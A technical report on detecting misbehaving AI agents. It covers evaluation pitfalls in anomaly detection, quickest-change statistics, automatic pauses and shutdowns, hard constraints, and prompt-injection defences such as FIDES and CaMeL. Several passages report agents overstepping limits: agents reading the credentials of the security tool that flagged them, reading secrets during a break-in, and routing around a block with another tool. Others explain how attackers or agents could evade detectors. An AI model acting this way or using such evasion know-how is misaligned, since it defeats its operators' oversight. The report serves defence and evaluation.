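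The semantic gap has narrowed, because a trajectory is mostly text and a language model can explain what looks wrong in it. But the model may still judge trajectories poorly. On the OpenClaw test set, where 14.8% of trajectories were labelled anomalous, language models without special training flagged 42% to 50%. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, flagged 18.2% after training on labelled examples and caught 81% of the labelled anomalies. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4 without such training.

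Those figures imply a precision of about 66% and a false positive rate of about 7%, or some 70,000 false alerts a day in the fleet. Even these figures may overstate the small model's performance. The same labelling process produced the training examples and the test answers, so the model may partly have learned to imitate that process, including its mistakes. The test also used only the trajectories with cleaner labels, which probably left out some of the hardest cases.

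### Made-up anomalies and balanced test sets

Because labelled anomalies are scarce, researchers often make their own, as Liu and colleagues did for TrajAD. For *Trajectory Guard*, GPT-5 inserted one to three invalid steps into copies of good plans. In one altered plan for a phone company's customer, upgrading a phone and adding international calls are followed by searching for new apps and checking for tower maintenance. A detector can find such steps because they are off topic, but an attacker would choose a step that fits, such as moving the customer's number to another phone.

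The same researchers added 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark, which is a sensible check on the made-up ones. But because this set contains only anomalies, it can measure only recall, and a program that flagged everything would score 100%.

Making one altered copy of each good plan also produces a set that is half anomalous. Erbacher found a network test set in which 40% of cases were attacks. A balanced set makes precision look better than it would be in use, and it contains too few harmless sessions to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of the 300 harmless sessions in a balanced set of 600, its false positive rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alerts a day in the fleet. Erbacher wants researchers to build separate data sets just for predicting the number of false positives.

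### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

In research on time series (measurements taken at regular intervals), it is standard to try many thresholds on the test data and report the best F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, describes this practice and uses it to give every detector its best chance. An operator can't do this with live sessions, because finding the best threshold requires knowing which sessions are harmful.

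The best threshold also depends on the base rate. The table below shows F1 scores for the invented detector from the start of this report at its three thresholds when 10% of sessions are harmful. The last column shows its scores when 1% are harmful.

| Threshold | F1 with 10% harmful | F1 with 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A paper that tested on the first mix would report 0.71 and recommend a threshold of 0.7, but an operator with the second mix would get 0.24 at that threshold. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) takes the sounder approach of choosing the threshold on a separate validation set and keeping it for the test. This stops the researchers from using the test answers to set the threshold, but the threshold will still be wrong if the validation set has an unrealistic base rate.

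### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage is when information from the test set reaches the detector during training. If a good plan is in the training set and its altered copy is in the test set, a detector could spot the inserted steps because it has memorized the original. The original and its copy therefore need to be in the same set.

Repeated tasks cause the same problem. Ma and colleagues ran the same 200 escape rooms with five models, with and without tools. Splitting those actions at random would put steps from the same room on both sides of the split, so a test on new tasks has to keep all of a room's steps on one side. To test detection on a new model, Liu and colleagues removed all of one model's OpenClaw sessions from the training data. Their small model kept its advantage, although the tasks still came from the same benchmark.

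Leakage can also affect language-model agents. If a model was trained on a public benchmark's answers, it may make fewer of the mistakes the detector is supposed to find. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by generating new tasks from about 10³⁷ possible combinations.

### How random scores came to look good

For years, a scoring method called point adjustment made the results of time-series detectors almost meaningless. If a detector flags any moment of an incident, the tester counts every moment of that incident as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that the method was based on the idea that a single alert during an incident may be enough for someone to react in time. In the paper's worked example, point adjustment raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

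Suppose a log covers 10,000 minutes, including ten incidents of 100 minutes each, and a program flags 2% of minutes at random. It flags about 20 minutes during incidents and 180 outside them, so its F1 is 0.03. The chance that it flags at least one minute of a given incident is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Point adjustment counts every minute of such an incident as detected, so the program is credited with about 867 of the 1,000 incident minutes. It still has only 180 false positives, and its F1 rises to 0.85.

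*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites Kim and colleagues' finding that random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmarks, ahead of leading detectors, but the lowest F1 without the adjustment.

Tests of agents can make the same mistake by counting recall in sessions and false positives in steps. If every session has 100 steps and a program flags 2% of steps at random, it will flag at least one step in 87% of harmful sessions. A paper could report this as 87% recall with a 2% false positive rate, even though the program flags the same share of harmless sessions. McHugh argued that the right unit is whatever the detector examines to make one decision, which may differ between detectors. Operators can compare detectors by converting both rates to sessions, since reviewers read whole sessions.

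*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) discusses several fixes. It recommends the composite F-score, which counts recall by incident but precision by moment, when one warning per incident is enough. The random program would score 0.18 on this measure. Another fix gives credit only for an alert within the first few moments of an incident. With a ten-minute limit, the random program would catch 18% of incidents instead of 87%. This fix suits agents well because a late alert may come after the damage.

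Better measures can still mislead if researchers run a detector many times and report only the best run. Lyu tested this by running programs with no skill on 250 time series with one anomaly each. A single run reached 90% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of the series, and the best of 41 runs did so on 60%. For the area under the precision–recall curve, the share rose only from 2% to 8%, because the precision of random alerts stays close to the base rate. Luck would affect AUROC less in a test with hundreds of separate incidents, but researchers should still publish how many runs they tried.

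### Three ways to estimate misses

A tester can inject incidents, for example by having the support agent send 50 invented customer records to an outside address that the company controls. The session should go through the usual logs, detector and reviewers, so that the test also reveals gaps in monitoring and triage. The tester needs to keep a private list of these sessions and remove them from the baseline afterwards, or the detector may learn that such exports are normal. Injection measures recall only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to inject, so it shares the main weakness of signatures.

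Replay tests a detector on past incidents. An operator can give the detector the original recording, which is the same every time, or run the agent on the task again, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, though the agent may behave differently. A recording shows when the detector would have raised an alert, but not what the agent would have done after a pause. Replay also covers only incidents that somebody noticed, and a detector will probably do better on those than on the ones everyone missed. Developers should set some incidents aside before tuning the detector so that the replay is a fair test.

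The third method compares two detectors that work independently, and it can estimate how many incidents neither of them found. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish in a lake. Suppose detector A finds 40 harmful sessions in a month, detector B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, which suggests that B catches about half of all harmful sessions. If B's 30 are half of them, about 60 exist:

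total ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different sessions out of an estimated 60, and missed about 10. A's recall is about 67% and B's is about 50%. Because the counts are small, chance error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that the sessions A catches are no easier for B to catch than the ones A misses. Suppose the month also included 40 ordinary-looking refunds to attackers, and both detectors look only at how often the agent uses each tool. Neither detector finds any of the refunds, so the estimate is still 60, but there were 100 harmful sessions, and 50 of them were missed by both detectors, not 10.

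A milder version of the problem occurs when both detectors favour conspicuous cases, which increases the overlap and so lowers the estimate. With 25 sessions on both lists instead of 20, the estimated total would be 48, with only 3 missed.

OpenAI announced that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported. If we treat the employees as the second detector, the formula gives an estimate of zero misses, even though both could overlook an agent that hides what it is doing. The estimate is more useful when the two detectors use different evidence, for example if one reads tool calls and the other reads only network traffic. Reviewers need to remove false positives from both lists before applying the formula.

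### How many cases does a test need?

If a detector's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent incidents is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 30 incidents and a miss rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. A tester who injects 30 incidents and sees no misses can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of incidents gives approximately this upper limit. The same calculation works for the false positive rate when a detector raises no alarms in a set of harmless sessions.

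| To support an error rate below | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Any error in the test raises the upper limit on the true error rate. If the detector misses 3 of the 30 incidents, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%. If one of 300,000 harmless sessions triggers an alert, the tester needs about 474,000 sessions in total to support a false positive rate below 0.001%.

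Small tests can support only weak conclusions. Canale and Soulis had no false positives on their 9 harmless workloads, which is consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 28%. They ran each workload five times, but the 45 runs are not independent cases because they repeat the same 9 workloads.

A large operator can easily collect 300,000 sessions, because the fleet runs that many in about seven hours. Only about three of them would be harmful, so reviewers need to check only the alerts. But seven hours on a Tuesday include no weekend or quarter-end, and 300,000 runs of the same few jobs provide little evidence about other work, so it would be better to spread the sample over several months.

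Misses are much harder to measure than false positives, because someone has to create or find every harmful case. Few companies will inject 300 different incidents, so a published miss rate will usually be far less certain than a published false positive rate.

### What should a published evaluation report?

The table shows the figures a buyer would need, with invented results for one detector. Recall should appear separately for each kind of harm, because a tester can change the overall figure by changing the mix of harms in the test.

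| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases and their source | 300 injected incidents, 50 of each of six kinds; 300,000 sessions of ordinary work over three months |
| Unit | One session, with an alert on any step counting as an alert on the session |
| Labels | Two people checked every alert and agreed on 94% |
| Threshold | 0.7, chosen on earlier data and fixed before the test |
| Versions tried | 12 on the earlier data, one on the test data |
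| Recall | 90% (270 of 300), with a 95% range of 86% to 93% |
| Recall on the hardest kind | 52% for redirected payments (26 of 50) |
| False positive rate | 0.1% (300 of 300,000) |
| Causes of false positives | 210 approved bulk exports, 60 software installations, 30 unexplained |
| Precision | 90% if 1 session in 100 is harmful, 0.9% if 1 in 100,000 is |
| Workload | 1,000 false alerts a day for a million sessions |
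| Detection delay | Median of 4 actions; more than 60 actions in 5% of detected incidents |
| Coverage | The detector scores 75% of the company's sessions |
| Unfamiliar agents | 71% recall on a model left out of training and tuning |

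## What should happen before a person has read the alert?

An agent that acts every two seconds takes 900 actions while a reviewer spends 30 minutes on an alert about it, and 30 actions even if the reviewer decides in one minute. Operators therefore have to choose in advance what the software should do on its own, both before a risky action and in the minutes after an alert.

### Checking before or after an action

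A detector that scores each action before the agent carries it out can block the first harmful one, but it also delays every harmless action. If an agent takes 900 actions in half an hour, scoring them all in advance at the speeds from the LumiMAS tests would add 51 seconds with the specialised detector and more than two hours with the fastest language-model judge, which took 8.4 seconds per log.

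If the detector scores actions afterwards, the agent never waits, but some harm happens before the detector can flag it. With an 8.4-second judge, the agent takes about four more actions before the verdict arrives. Help Net Security explains that Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works afterwards, outside the path of the live request, so it does not delay the request. The customer's application can fetch the findings and, when severity and probability pass set thresholds, block later tool calls or halt a later turn of the conversation. For the agent that copied a whole catalogue, this could stop the later batches but could not recover the earlier ones.

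An operator can also check only some kinds of action. For example, it might let the support agent read records freely but hold every refund and outgoing email for a check. If 20 of the agent's 900 actions are refunds or emails, the slow judge adds less than three minutes in total. Sorting the actions correctly is harder than it looks, though. Reading a record changes nothing in the database, but an agent that has read it can pass it on through any tool the operator forgot to include in the list of actions to check.

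Delaying an action's effect is sometimes less disruptive than delaying the agent. If outgoing email sits in a queue for ten minutes, the detector can analyze 300 more actions before each message leaves the company, and the agent can carry on with other work.

### The price of waiting for more evidence

A detector that alerts on weaker evidence can raise an alert sooner, but it produces more false positives. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) defines the field's aim as detecting a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms within a set limit. In one of its examples, the average of a noisy signal with a standard deviation of 1 shifts from 0 to 0.1. Nobody could see the shift on a chart, and an optimal method for this kind of problem took about 500 measurements to detect it.

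The field began in factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart plotted measurements of a production process and raised an alarm when one fell outside set limits. His rule ignored all earlier measurements, which made it slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, which is the CUSUM method. The simple version described earlier subtracts a fixed allowance from each step's score. The full version scores each action by how much more likely it would be if the agent were misbehaving:

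*z* = ln( P(action | misbehaving) / P(action | normal) )

*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + *z*)

Suppose 30% of the support agent's actions normally read customer records, and 45% would do so if an attacker had hijacked it. Each read adds ln(0.45/0.30), or 0.41, to the total, and any other action subtracts 0.24. While the agent behaves normally, the total tends to fall by about 0.05 per action and keeps returning to zero. After a hijacking, it rises by about 0.05 per action.

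That average rise is *D*, the information that each action carries about the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let *G* be the mean number of actions between false positives. A threshold of ln(*G*) keeps false positives at least *G* actions apart on average, and a total that rises by *D* per action takes roughly this many actions to reach it:

delay ≈ ln(*G*) / *D*

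*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives the same expression for the shortest average delay that any method can achieve when *G* is very large.

| Mean actions between false positives | Delay if *D* = 0.05 | Delay if *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 actions | 18 actions |
| 1,000,000 | 276 actions | 28 actions |

With a *D* of 0.05, making false positives 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by 92 actions, from about 6 minutes to about 9. If 100 copies of the agent run continuously, the same change reduces false positives from one about every 3 minutes to one every 5.6 hours. For most operators, that reduction is worth the longer delay. The formula overstates the delay at these values of *G*. A closer approximation gives delays of about 105 and 196 actions, but the difference between them is almost the same.

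Collecting better evidence saves more time than lowering the threshold. Doubling *D* halves the delay, and reading the text of tool calls may raise *D* greatly when the harm is in the text. Tripwires are an extreme case. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so a single use would be strong evidence of trouble. OpenAI is adding some tripwires to its research network.

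Any method that accumulates evidence can be too slow for short sessions. To flag only about 0.1% of harmless sessions of 200 actions each, a detector needs a *G* of about 200,000. With a *D* of 0.05, the formula gives a delay of 244 actions, and the closer approximation gives about 164. If an attacker takes over halfway through, the session will usually end before the alert.

### Why agents strain the theory

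The formula assumes that normal behaviour and misbehaviour each follow a known pattern, that each action is independent of earlier ones, and that the agent switches patterns only once. The theory works well when such assumptions hold. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) compared four methods, including CUSUM, on data from a bell curve whose average jumps between two known values, and found the theoretical approximations reasonable to excellent.

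An operator may have plenty of records of an agent's normal work but rarely knows in advance how it will misbehave, because an attacker chooses the pattern. If the attacker raises the support agent's share of reads to 36%, rather than the 45% assumed for an attack, the average contribution to CUSUM's running total is slightly negative. The total then keeps returning to zero, and the detector may run for a very long time without an alert. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM performs worse when the real patterns differ from the assumed ones.

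Normal behaviour can change too. If a product recall raised the share of reads to 38%, the total would climb and the detector would usually raise an alert within an hour, although nothing was wrong. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (2024) addresses this case by separating bad changes from harmless "confusing" ones and counting alerts that follow a confusing change as false alarms.

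Actions also depend on one another. Agents often repeat the same kind of step, and Deng's agents followed 68% of executing steps with another executing step. With a threshold of 9.2, or ln(10,000), 23 harmless reads in a row are enough to take the total from zero to an alert. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe methods for dependent data, but to use them the operator has to know how the actions depend on each other.

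Misbehaviour can also stop soon after it starts. If an agent leaks one record and then does 50 ordinary tasks, the total can fall back to zero. For such short bursts, the chance of catching them at all is a more useful measure than the average delay.

Wang and Xie discuss several remedies, including running several totals in parallel, each designed to detect a different kind of misbehaviour, and using a method that estimates the new pattern as data arrives. Every extra total adds false positives unless the operator raises the thresholds, and the more flexible methods generally need more memory and computation. The formula is still useful for comparing designs, but an operator who wants to know the actual delay should measure it with injected incidents.

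### Responses that do not wait for a reviewer

After an alert, the software can respond in ways that range from a small inconvenience to a complete stop.

| Automatic response | What can still go wrong | Cost when the alert is false | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Any harmful action, at a lower rate | The task finishes later | Yes, at once |
| Ask the user | The user approves a harmful action | An interruption, and a long wait if the user is away | Yes, but not what the user approved |
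| Pause the session | Other copies continue | Missed deadlines and half-finished changes | Usually, if the software saved the session |
| Withdraw credentials | The agent uses logins that the operator does not control | Every program that shares the login stops | Yes, after somebody restores access and restarts the work |
| Shut the agent down | Other copies continue | Unsaved work is lost | Only by starting again |

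Slowing an agent to one action a minute would cut the number it can take during a half-hour review from 900 to 30. This works well against bulk copying but would not stop a refund to an attacker's account, which takes only one action. Asking the user to approve the refund can stop it, unless the user is the thief, but this relies on the user paying attention, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

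Pausing an agent preserves its work but can leave other systems in an inconsistent state. If an agent is moving customer accounts to a new database, a pause halfway through may leave some customers in both databases and some in neither. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent safe stopping points and letting it finish the current step, unless that step triggered the alert.

Withdrawing credentials is necessary when the operator can't be sure that stopping the program will keep it stopped. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because somebody could restart it with the same identity and permissions. AWS recommends that software carry out the containment in this order:

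1. Copy the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. Block all its permissions but keep the account itself as evidence.
3. Notify the systems that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

More than one person then has to authorise the agent's return. AWS also recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter.

Copying the evidence first protects it, but the agent keeps running in the meantime. If the copy takes a minute, an agent that acts every two seconds takes 30 more actions. Pausing the agent first would prevent most of them. Shared logins are another problem, because withdrawing one also cuts off harmless agents. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for the package store.

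The appropriate response depends on the precision of the alerts. The fleet's first detector had a precision of 0.9%, and adding a second stage raised it to 30%. The costs below are invented. The gain is the average damage that the response prevents, minus the average cost of applying it to harmless sessions.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Damage prevented if it is true | Gain per alert at 0.9% precision | Gain per alert at 30% precision |
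|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $2 | $8,000 | $70 | $2,399 |
| Pause | $50 | $15,000 | $85 | $4,465 |
| Withdraw credentials | $1,000 | $19,000 | –$820 | $5,000 |

Given these figures, the company should pause the agent after an alert from the first stage and withdraw its credentials if the second stage confirms the alert. A pause is worthwhile even though more than 99% of paused sessions are harmless, because it causes little disruption and the operator can reverse it.

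Automatic responses also give attackers something new to exploit. Someone who knows what triggers a pause could stop a company's agents without gaining access to anything, by planting text that makes the agents look hijacked. A milder first response limits what such an attack can achieve.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI changed its rules after the July break-in. Fortune reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the company's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI's later account limits this rule to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. Responders may also end the experiments concerned.

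If both half-hours run their full length, an agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions between detection and the pause. A detection delay of 184 actions brings the total to 1,984. Halving that delay would prevent 92 actions, while pausing the agent automatically at detection would prevent 1,800.

The rule mainly affects alerts that nobody can settle in time. For example, 5 of 100 severe alerts might be true, and responders might be able to correctly settle 60% of the true alerts and 60% of the false ones within half an hour. If they stop only the activities they can show to be harmful, they stop 3 of the 5 harmful activities and no harmless ones. If they stop every activity they can't show to be harmless, they stop all 5 harmful activities and 38 harmless ones.

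Under the new rule, responders must show that an alert was false to let the run continue. Previously, they could let it continue unless they had a reason to stop it. After the port-sweep alert on 27 June, the on-call staff knew what the agents were doing and still let the run continue. The new rule would not have allowed this, because the alert was not false.

Much depends on what counts as a false positive. A responder could argue that a port sweep is normal in a test of hacking skills and close the alert as harmless. OpenAI's technical report sets a strict standard by requiring responders to determine "conclusively" that the alert is a false positive. But a pause is disruptive, so a responder who is still unsure after 29 minutes has an incentive to call the alert a false positive. To check for this, OpenAI could have a second person review a random sample of the alerts that responders cleared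 just before the deadline.

A plausible explanation in the agent's written reasoning should not be enough to clear an alert either. According to Fortune, research, including work at Anthropic, has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

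OpenAI plans to rely less on the responders over time. It is working on software that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not answer within a short period, and on tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent or task. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the example above, a system that immediately shut down every flagged activity would also stop 95 harmless ones. OpenAI has not published the precision of its severe alerts, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to being able to automate shutdowns without stopping too much harmless work.

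A pause would be a less disruptive intermediate step. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model already works this way. A false pause in a single session briefly delays one user, but in a large training run it would idle thousands of machines, which may be why OpenAI still gives people half an hour.

### Unread warnings and automatic halts in the stock market

Stock trading became too fast for human supervision long before AI agents did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a trading firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

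A technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. When the market opened at 9:30, old code on that server began sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

An hour and a half earlier, starting at about 8:01, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error connected to the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

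After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not raise alerts or show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, so staff looked for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

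Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a 30-minute review would have cost roughly $300 million. Staff could have disconnected the router before they understood the fault, which would have given them time to look for it safely. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also faulted Knight for lacking automatic limits, a kind of hard constraint, on orders before they reached the market.

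Stock exchanges also have automatic pauses. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the "limit up-limit down" mechanism, approved in 2012, which prevents trades in a share after a large, sudden change in its price. It had a severe test on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most actively traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% before the market opened.

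The mechanism then halted trading 1,278 times, according to the SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares), or about three halts per product. Eighty percent of such products had no halts.

Another safeguard had helped to trigger the halts. Measures against a sell-off had delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders lacked the prices they needed to value funds that held those shares. Fund prices fell rapidly and set off the halts. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, so the halts also interrupted the recovery.

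These halts responded to real price movements. A comment letter to the SEC credits the mechanism with preventing a significant number of clearly erroneous trades, but also argues that five minutes was too short for the market to settle and that some securities halted again immediately after reopening.

The SEC later approved a change to the reference price for shares that had not traded in the opening auction, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*. In anomaly detection terms, this corrected the baseline, and it was intended to prevent halts that did not reflect extraordinary volatility. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2017) then changed how trading resumes after a halt, which a commentator in Markets Media expected to reduce repeated pauses in the same share or fund.

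Pauses could spread among agents in a similar way. If a detector pauses one agent, others that depend on it may retry their requests hundreds of times, and the retries may trigger more alerts. AWS's safe fallbacks are meant to prevent this. When an agent restarts after a reviewer clears a CUSUM alert, the software has to reset the total to zero, or the next few actions may trigger the same alert again.

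When an exchange halts trading in a share, traders send in new orders and an auction turns them into a price. Pausing an agent produces no new information of this kind, so it achieves little unless a reviewer or another detector examines the trajectory. Exchanges also have an agreed reference price for every share, while operators often disagree about what is normal for an agent.

Unlike Knight's faulty code, an agent may look for another way to do its task after it is blocked, as Codex did when it switched to a different download tool. Exchanges also enforce halts on their own machines, which a trading program does not control. An operator cannot rely on a pause in the same way if the agent can reach the system that is supposed to pause it. In July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the security tool that had just raised an alert about them.

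## When is a hard constraint better than a detector?

Pausing an agent after an alert cannot undo what it did before the alert. A hard constraint refuses the action itself, so there is no detection delay. A company with an agent that buys office supplies could use five kinds:

| Constraint | Example | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's login can place orders but can't edit supplier records | Nobody can edit supplier records with that login | The agent can't get hold of a stronger login |
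| List of allowed destinations | The agent's machine can connect only to 12 suppliers | No data goes straight to any other address | All traffic passes through the filter, and none of the 12 sites forwards data elsewhere |
| Spending or rate cap | $2,000 in any hour | The agent can't spend more than that in an hour | The cap counts every payment before the money leaves |
| Isolation | The agent runs on a separate virtual machine | Damage stays on that machine | The software that separates the machines has no usable flaw, and no shared service offers a way round it |
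| Required approval | A manager must approve any order above $500 | No such order goes out without a manager's approval | The agent can't split a large order into small ones, or approve its own |

Approval is the weakest protection of the five, because it guarantees only that somebody agreed. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The software must also ensure that the agent does what the person approved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a gate where each approval works only once, for the exact bytes of one command, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless command and then run a different one.

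A permission restricts only the login it is set on, so an intruder can get around it by finding a login with wider permissions. During the break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents used a credential from a Hugging Face machine to read that machine's details, but OpenAI reports that the agent's attempts to read stored secrets failed. Other agents had found credentials with wider permissions, and they did read secrets.

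### A faulty purchasing agent

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent place a $50 order every second. If a detector takes five minutes to raise an alert and the software then stops the agent at once, the agent will have placed 300 orders and spent $15,000. A cap of $2,000 an hour lets the first 40 orders through and blocks the rest, so the burst costs $2,000.

The cap does not stop the agent, though. A fault or a thief that stays just under $2,000 an hour can spend almost $48,000 a day without being refused. If the agent normally spends $1,400 a day, a detector can easily notice this. An hourly check that alerts when the day's total reaches four times the usual amount would stop the agent after three hours, when it had spent about $6,000.

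| Protection | $50 a second, for up to a day | Just under $2,000 an hour, for up to a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,320,000 | $48,000 |
| Detector | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Cap | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Both | $2,000 | $6,000 |

With a damage rate of *r* dollars an hour and a detection delay of *d* hours, the detector alone allows a loss of *r* × *d*, which has no upper limit because *r* can be anything. A cap of *L* dollars an hour adds a limit that doesn't depend on *r*:

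loss ≤ *L* × (*d*, rounded up to whole hours)

If the cap resets on the hour, the agent can spend $2,000 just before ten o'clock and another $2,000 just after, so the cap should cover any 60-minute period. If the company runs 100 copies of the agent, each with its own cap, together they can spend $200,000 an hour.

### Choosing between them

The damage done before an alert matters most when it is fast and nobody can undo it. The main cost of a constraint is the harmless work it refuses. A constraint is therefore worth adding to a detector when:

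incidents × extra damage prevented > harmless refusals × cost of each refusal

In the example, the cap saves $13,000 more per burst than the detector. If the cap refuses two legitimate orders a month, and sorting out each one takes $40 of staff time, it costs $80 a month. It pays for itself if the company would otherwise have at least one such burst every 13 years.

The calculation gives a different result for the support agent that sends a refund to an attacker's bank account. The company could refuse every refund to an account the customer hasn't used before. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month and 3% of the customers have changed banks, the rule refuses 300 harmless refunds. At $10 per refusal, that costs $3,000 a month, perhaps to prevent one $200 theft. Whether a new account is suspicious depends on the conversation that led to it, which a detector can analyze but a simple rule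 can't.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Can somebody write the rule in advance? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the customer database | Only from a backup | Yes, because no task requires it | Constraint |
| Sending records to an unknown address | No | Yes, as a list of known addresses | Constraint |
| Paying a refund into a new account | Sometimes | No, because it depends on the customer | Detector that checks before payment |
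| Reading 2,000 records | Yes, if they stay inside the company | No, because it depends on the task | Detector |

The refund is an awkward case because the harm is fast and hard to reverse but depends on context. Code can briefly hold every refund to a new account, like the queued emails described earlier, while a detector or a person decides which ones to stop.

### Restricting what outside text can trigger

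Since 2025, researchers have tried to address prompt injection by restricting what an agent can do after reading text from outside. The aim is to avoid having to tell an attacker's instruction from ordinary text, which code can't do reliably and which would otherwise seem to call for a detector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

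They describe six designs. In the strictest, the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a looser one, it writes its whole plan before reading anything. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general point that bad data can do harm through the details of a tool call, even if the agent never follows an instruction in it.

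In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each piece of data by whether it came from a trusted source. After the agent reads something untrusted, everything it does counts as untrusted too, and code blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers. Their system, FIDES, makes this less restrictive by keeping untrusted text in sealed variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a second model that has no tools to extract something from it.

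They tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted injections. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Email and files | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with enforced rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with enforced rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

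The rules reduced the number of successful injections against the ordinary agent from 152 to zero, but they also lowered its average completion rate across the four areas from 84% to 42%. FIDES recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the sealed variables better.

Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other designs have the same difficulty. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences judge an agent's actions against the user's original request, and that most can't support tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

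Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared five designs on AgentDojo with 15 openly available models, most of them small:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 |

In every defence here except CapLite, the agent's own model writes the rules that code then enforces, so the code can perfectly enforce a wrong rule. In Progent, the model writes a list of what the agent may do, and a mistake in that list lets an attack through or blocks harmless work. In CaMeL, the model writes a program, and a mistake usually means that the program doesn't run, which happened in 68% of sessions with one model.

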